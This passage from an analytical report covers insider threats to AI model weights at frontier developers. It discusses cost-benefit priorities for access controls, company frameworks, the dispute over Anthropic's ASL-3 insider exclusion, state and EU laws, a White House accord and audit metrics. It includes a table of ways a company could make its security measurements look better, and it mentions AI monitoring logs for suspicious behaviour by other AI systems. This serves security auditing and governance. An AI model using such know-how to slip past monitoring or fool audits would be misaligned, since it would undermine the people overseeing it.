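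### Which habits to change first

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that many ISL2 measures cost little compared with the protection they provide, but leave companies to set priorities within each level. On the evidence about each research habit, a sensible order would run from the best bargain to the worst:

| Priority | Change | Protection gained | Research lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Remove unused permissions, shared accounts and exposed keys | High, for weights and insights | Almost none |
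| 2 | Register copies of weights and delete forgotten ones | High, for weights | An occasional repeated experiment |
| 3 | Use company devices and review the logs of people who leave | Moderate; best against large files | Some convenience |
| 4 | Share sensitive documents with teams that need them instead of the whole company | High against casual readers and stolen passwords | Some chance discoveries |
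| 5 | Give temporary access to weights through restricted interfaces | High, for weights | Delays, especially in interpretability |
| 6 | Review papers, and set rules for outside conversations | Moderate for papers, low for conversations | Recognition, and corrections from outsiders |
| 7 | Put formal compartments between teams | High for complex recipes, lower for short ideas | Combinations of ideas from different teams |
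| 8 | Divide knowledge within a team | Low against ordinary insiders, high against a state's recruiters | A large part of daily collaboration |
| 9 | Ban travel and require staff to live on site | Uncertain | Many of the researchers, who would quit |

Suppose 2,000 people can read a model's weights, but 1,700 of them haven't done so for a year. If each person has a 1 in 10,000 chance of stealing the weights in a given year, removing the unused permissions cuts the yearly risk of theft from 18 percent to 3 percent. This would interrupt hardly any experiments. A few people will need their access back, and the company can restore it the same day.

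Dividing a team's knowledge is much less worthwhile at the same rate of theft. Suppose 30 people know a whole training recipe, and the company divides it so that only three do. The yearly risk that someone leaks all of it falls from 0.3 percent to 0.03 percent, a reduction of about a quarter of a percentage point, compared with 15 points from removing unused permissions. All 30 people now find it harder to do their jobs, and each can still leak part of the recipe.

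The comparison changes if a foreign state is recruiting the team. If each of the 30 has a 1 percent chance of leaking in a given year, the chance that the whole recipe leaks is 26 percent, and dividing the knowledge cuts that to 3 percent. A company should therefore reserve this measure for the few insights that a state would try hard to steal and that would stay valuable long enough to justify the lost research.

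How much the fourth and fifth changes would hinder research is the hardest to predict, because it depends on how well the company carries them out. A researcher who gets a useful summary within an hour loses little, but one who waits a week may give up on the idea. A company could introduce the changes in a few randomly chosen teams first, then compare them with the remaining teams on how many experiments they finish and how often they use other teams' work. The second measure matters because a team that has stopped exploring may still finish plenty of experiments.

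## Company commitments and legal duties on insider access

A developer would have trouble proving to outsiders that it had made all the easier changes, and it could publish a reassuring policy without making any of them. Outsiders learn about these measures mostly from safety frameworks, in which companies explain how they will handle dangerous capabilities, and from the system cards released with new models. Some laws now require such documents, but companies still decide most of what goes into them.

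### What five developers promise

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) discusses insiders in more detail than the other four developers' frameworks, which date from 2025:

| Developer and document | Insiders covered | Controls named | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy (July 2026) | Staff, and AI systems working inside the company | Its existing security standard, plus central logs that AI searches for worrying behavior | The company, a yearly outside review of procedures, and outside experts for some reports |
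| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) and GPT-5 system card (August 2025) | Staff in general, through an insider-risk program | Access control, monitoring and limits on outgoing data | An internal advisory group and a board committee |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) | No separate definition | RAND's SL2 for most dangerous capabilities, and SL3 or SL4 for AI that greatly speeds up AI research | Internal governance bodies |
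| Meta, Frontier AI Framework (February 2025) | Everyone outside a core research team | Restricted access to high-risk models, and protection against hacking and exfiltration | Senior managers |
| xAI, Risk Management Framework (August 2025) | No separate definition | Security good enough to stop a "motivated non-state actor" | Its own staff |

Google chose SL2, but RAND designed SL3, not SL2, to stop insiders. A Google model could therefore be able to help someone build a weapon and still not require defenses designed to stop insiders. xAI's wording presumably covers an engineer who steals for himself, but it's unclear whether it covers one paid by a foreign agency. Meta's core team could be 20 people or 500.

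*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay on models that companies use internally, credits OpenAI with an unusual commitment. OpenAI says that models with "Critical" capabilities, its highest grade, need extra security during development, "regardless of whether or when they are externally deployed". But the essay points out that OpenAI may never test some internal versions for those capabilities, and that developers generally say little about what the extra security would be.

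### The dispute over Anthropic's ASL-3 standard

Anthropic activated its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) security standard in May 2025. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required the standard to make the company "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". The attackers it listed included criminal hackers, corporate espionage teams and Anthropic's own employees.

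A footnote defined "basic" insiders as those with no access to systems that process model weights, and "sophisticated" insiders as those who had standing access to those systems or could request temporary access. Anthropic promised controls against basic insiders but excluded sophisticated insiders, and any insider working for a state, from the standard.

The definition of "sophisticated" is based on access, regardless of skill. It includes an ordinary engineer on the night roster who can ask for four hours' access to a failed training run. The standard therefore left out employees who could already reach the weights; among employees, it covered only those who would have to break in.

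Anthropic widened this exclusion on May 14, 2025, eight days before it activated the standard. Until then, it had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", according to its version history, which describes the change as a minor revision (Anthropic, 2026).

A critic later argued that Anthropic was breaking even the narrower promise. Amazon, Google and Microsoft run Claude in their data centers, so an executive at one of them could give a corporate espionage team physical access to machines that hold the weights. Anthropic had promised protection against such teams, and the critic thought no reasonable reader would call another company's staff "insiders". He thought such a theft was unlikely, and estimated about a 6 percent chance that any of the three companies would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year.

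A defender of the policy replied that an insider is anyone with authorized access, which is close to CISA's definition, and said he would push for clearer wording in the next version. He also said that at this level of capability he worried mainly about terrorists and other small groups, and much less about a cloud company stealing from its customer.

His reading is normal in the security profession, but it fits the document poorly, because Anthropic had listed "internal employees" as the group in scope and dealt with vendors and outside data centers separately. The reading also makes the promise much weaker. The critic estimated that the broad definition would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people from the standard, whereas he and others had assumed it would exclude 50 to 100.

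In October 2024 Anthropic published a non-binding list of planned measures, several of which were aimed at the employees the standard left out. Anyone who needed the weights would have to give a reason, use a hardware security key and get a colleague's approval, and would then receive only temporary access. The company also planned fake copies of the weights and regular sweeps for listening devices. It did not promise that these controls would stop someone with access.

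### Anthropic's policy since July 2026

Version 3.4 took effect on July 8, 2026, the fifth version in less than five months. Anthropic now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and the strongest language about insiders is in the recommendations.

For AI that could replace its research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress, Anthropic recommends that even malicious insiders with the highest level of access be unable to get significant help in causing a catastrophe. This would probably require compartments, controls or monitoring that apply even to the chief executive. Security against outside attackers would be roughly SL4. Anthropic writes that it can't commit to these recommendations unilaterally. It promises to delay development until it has a strong argument for safety, but only if it has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon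 have one.

The commentary *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* praised the February version for saying that security "must" now protect against insiders. That reading overstates the commitment, at least for the July text. The company plans to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, which doesn't by itself add protection against the people the 2025 footnote left out.

Anthropic also plans to log all critical development work centrally and use AI to search the logs for suspicious behavior by people, including employees with access to model weights, or by other AI systems. This state, which the company calls "eyes on everything," is a goal in its Frontier Safety Roadmap. Anthropic says such goals are not hard commitments, though it will publicly grade its progress.

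Outside checks on Anthropic's commitments are limited. A third party reviews each year whether the company followed its main procedures, but not whether they worked. Anthropic must get a full outside review of a risk report only if the report covers a model past the research-automation threshold and leaves out important information, or if the trust that helps oversee the company asks for one. At least 200 employees receive the unredacted reports, which makes it harder for managers to hide a problem but also gives all those employees a document that may describe the company's security weaknesses.

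### SL2, SL3 or somewhere in between

Three published estimates of developers' security levels differ. In 2025 Google described Gemini 2.5 as aligned with SL2. That May, Thiergart estimated that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4 and some far behind. She said this was her own assessment and that nobody had stated it publicly. A year later, *Closing the AI Security Gap* put leading developers at roughly SL3.

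The estimates could all be right. Companies may have improved within a year, and Google's estimate covered one model while the others covered an industry. Evaluators also apply the levels differently. RAND's levels are cumulative, so a company with 19 of the 20 measures required for SL3 is strictly at SL2, though most people would call it "roughly SL3". If the missing measure is the limit on how many people can copy the weights, the strict rating is more useful.

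Some companies also adopt measures from a higher security level before they have finished a lower one. Anthropic described notable security controls in its February 2026 Risk Report, and *Closing the AI Security Gap* identifies one of them, allowing only approved programs to run, as an SL4 measure. Anthropic's egress limits also resemble an SL4 control, but they work through the network, while RAND asks for limits in hardware.

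Incidents don't settle the question either. The April 2026 intrusion into Anthropic's Mythos model makes a claim of SL3 seem overstated, but the outsiders apparently never reached the weights, and RAND's levels rate how well a company protects those. A company with no known incidents may have good security, or it may have been lucky or failed to notice a theft.

An outsider would need access lists, logs and test results to decide between the estimates. Companies have a fair reason to withhold some of this, since a list of missing controls would help a thief, but secrecy also protects companies that exaggerate their security. No widely accepted body certifies companies against RAND's levels, so a developer can call itself "aligned" with one and decide what that means.

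### Laws in California, the European Union and New York

Three laws deal with the theft of weights from developers of the most capable models:

| | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act and its code of practice | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train a model with over 10²⁶ operations | Providers of models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Large developers, defined much as in California |
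| Duty about insiders | Publish and follow a framework that describes how the company protects weights | Set a security goal that includes insider threats, and take suitable measures | Publish and follow a similar framework |
| Report of an incident | To the state within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | To the EU's AI Office, within five days for stolen weights | To the state within 72 hours |
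| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Start | January 1, 2026 | Duties in August 2025, fines from August 2026 | January 1, 2027 |

SB 53 explicitly covers insiders by requiring large developers to explain how they secure unreleased model weights against unauthorized modification or transfer "by internal or external parties". Each developer must review its framework every year and publish any important change, with reasons, within 30 days. It may redact trade secrets and security details if it explains why and keeps the full text for five years. Only the state attorney general can sue to enforce the law.

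The law sets no minimum level of security. A company could write in its framework that managers grant access at their discretion, and it would break the law only if it didn't follow that policy or made a materially false statement about it. This gives developers a reason to keep their promises vague. If a developer promises a second approval for every copy of the weights, it breaks its framework the first time a manager skips that approval. It probably never would if it promised only "appropriate access controls."

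SB 53 also requires little disclosure after a theft. Stolen weights count as a critical safety incident only if the theft leads to death or injury. If an employee sold a model to a rival and no one was hurt, the developer would not have to tell the state. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 was stricter and covered thefts that raised the risk of serious harm. Later amendments largely modeled the act on SB 53, which probably narrows the duty to report thefts.

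The EU is much more specific. The AI Act requires only an adequate level of cybersecurity, but the code of practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a way to show they comply. Its measures include background checks on employees and contractors who could get access to unreleased weights, a register of every device and location that stores them, and an audit, at least every six months, of who may access them. Companies can use other measures that achieve the same result. A model is exempt if a more capable one is already free to download.

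OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the EU's whole General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, and xAI signed only its safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, so it must show another way that it complies with the AI Act. Signatories send the AI Office their frameworks and reports on their models, but the public may see only summaries. European officials may therefore know which developers check their contractors when customers and researchers considering jobs at those companies do not.

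All three laws concentrate on weights, so a developer could satisfy most of these rules while letting every employee read its unpublished training methods. This focus is partly justified, because stolen weights can endanger the public, while a stolen efficiency trick mainly hurts the company that lost it. But it leaves algorithmic insights to trade-secret law, which helps only after a theft.

### The White House's orders and accord

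On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six companies signed an accord on AI safety. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it has four layers:

1. Companies monitor their models' capabilities and behavior, and make sure that models don't break into systems unintentionally.
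2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator also checks the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them.

Press accounts of the two-page text do not mention employees' access or stolen weights. The third layer could still be useful, because an auditor checking whether a company's controls work could reasonably ask who can copy its models. Amazon and Microsoft, whose data centers hold other developers' weights, did not sign the text.

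The accord creates no legal duty. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no way to enforce it. Basu (2026) sums up part of the deal as "police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. The executive order that Trump signed the same day only tells federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

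An earlier order, Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), dated June 2, does mention insider risk. It set up a voluntary arrangement for the most capable models. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified test of their hacking ability. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) explains that a developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before a wider release, subject to protections that cover insider risk.

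These protections are for developers that share their models, so they presumably concern government staff more than the developers' own employees. There is good reason for them, since a government employee leaked access to xAI's models in 2025 and the NSA lost secrets to Edward Snowden. Mondaq notes that the order rules out mandatory licensing, but that refusing to take part could damage a company's reputation and attract scrutiny. The details of the protections are hard to judge because the White House finalized its testing framework in August but had still not released it when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden as concerns about threats mount*.

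### Exceptions, old access and favors

A company can follow its written rules and still have weak security. Suppose the policy allows exceptions, and a director properly records one that gives six engineers 48 hours' access to the full weights before a release. When the release slips, someone extends the access by removing the end date, and all six engineers still have it eight months later.

An employee asks to copy a checkpoint. The rules require a second approval, so he asks a friend whose own request he approved the day before. The friend approves it in four seconds. An auditor who reads only the paperwork will find a policy, a justified exception and two names on the request.

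A stricter policy would change little here, because none of these people meant harm and each did what a helpful colleague would do.

### Evidence an auditor could collect

An auditor can learn more from a company's systems than from its policies. The most useful measurements are fairly cheap, because the systems that control access already record most of the data:

| Measurement | What it would reveal | How a company could make it look better |
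|---|---|---|
| Number of people who can copy, run code on or query the weights | Whether access matches the work | Leave out people who get in through a service account |
| Days since each permission was last used | Access that nobody withdrew | Run a script that opens every file once a month |
| Number of exceptions past their end date | Whether temporary access is temporary | Record exceptions without an end date |
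| Time reviewers take, and the share of requests they refuse | Approvals given as favors or out of habit | Tell reviewers to wait a minute before clicking |
| Copies of weights missing from the register | Whether the company knows what it has | Search only the official servers |
| Hours between a resignation and the reduction of access | Whether managers tell the security team promptly | Count only people who left on good terms |
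| Share of test thefts that succeed, and time until someone notices | Whether the controls work together | Warn the security team before the test |

The first number needs particular care because an access list may include a service account but omit the researchers who can run jobs under it. The auditor should ask for an ordinary researcher's account and test what it can access. She should also count the cloud company's administrators, even if the developer's definition of "insider" excludes them.

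She can check a random sample instead of every record. Suppose 5 percent of a company's temporary permissions never ended. If she picks 60 at random, the chance of finding at least one that never ended is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95 percent. If she finds none, she can be fairly confident that the true share is below 5 percent. The company must not choose the sample, since it would naturally pick the team with the tidiest records.

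Red-team exercises, in which testers play the thief, need more attempts than companies may expect. If reviewers refuse all of 20 realistic bad requests, their long-run approval rate for such requests could still be as high as 14 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence. After 100 refusals with no approvals, that upper limit falls to about 3 percent. A company that reports a single successful exercise has shown very little, especially if it did not let the team start with an employee's account.

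The auditor also needs some independence. Anthropic bars anyone with a financial interest in the company or a close personal relationship with its staff, including a shared home, from reviewing its risk reports. Researchers at rival companies are often friends or housemates, so this rule could exclude many of the people best qualified to do the work. Former intelligence staff and bank auditors would have fewer such ties, but they would need a researcher's help.

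Companies could publish some of the results without helping thieves. A list of open weaknesses should go only to the board, the auditor and perhaps a regulator. But a company could disclose, for example, that fewer than 50 people can copy the weights, down from 300 a year earlier. A foreign recruiter could do little with that information, and outsiders could compare the number with RAND's limit of 20 people at SL3.
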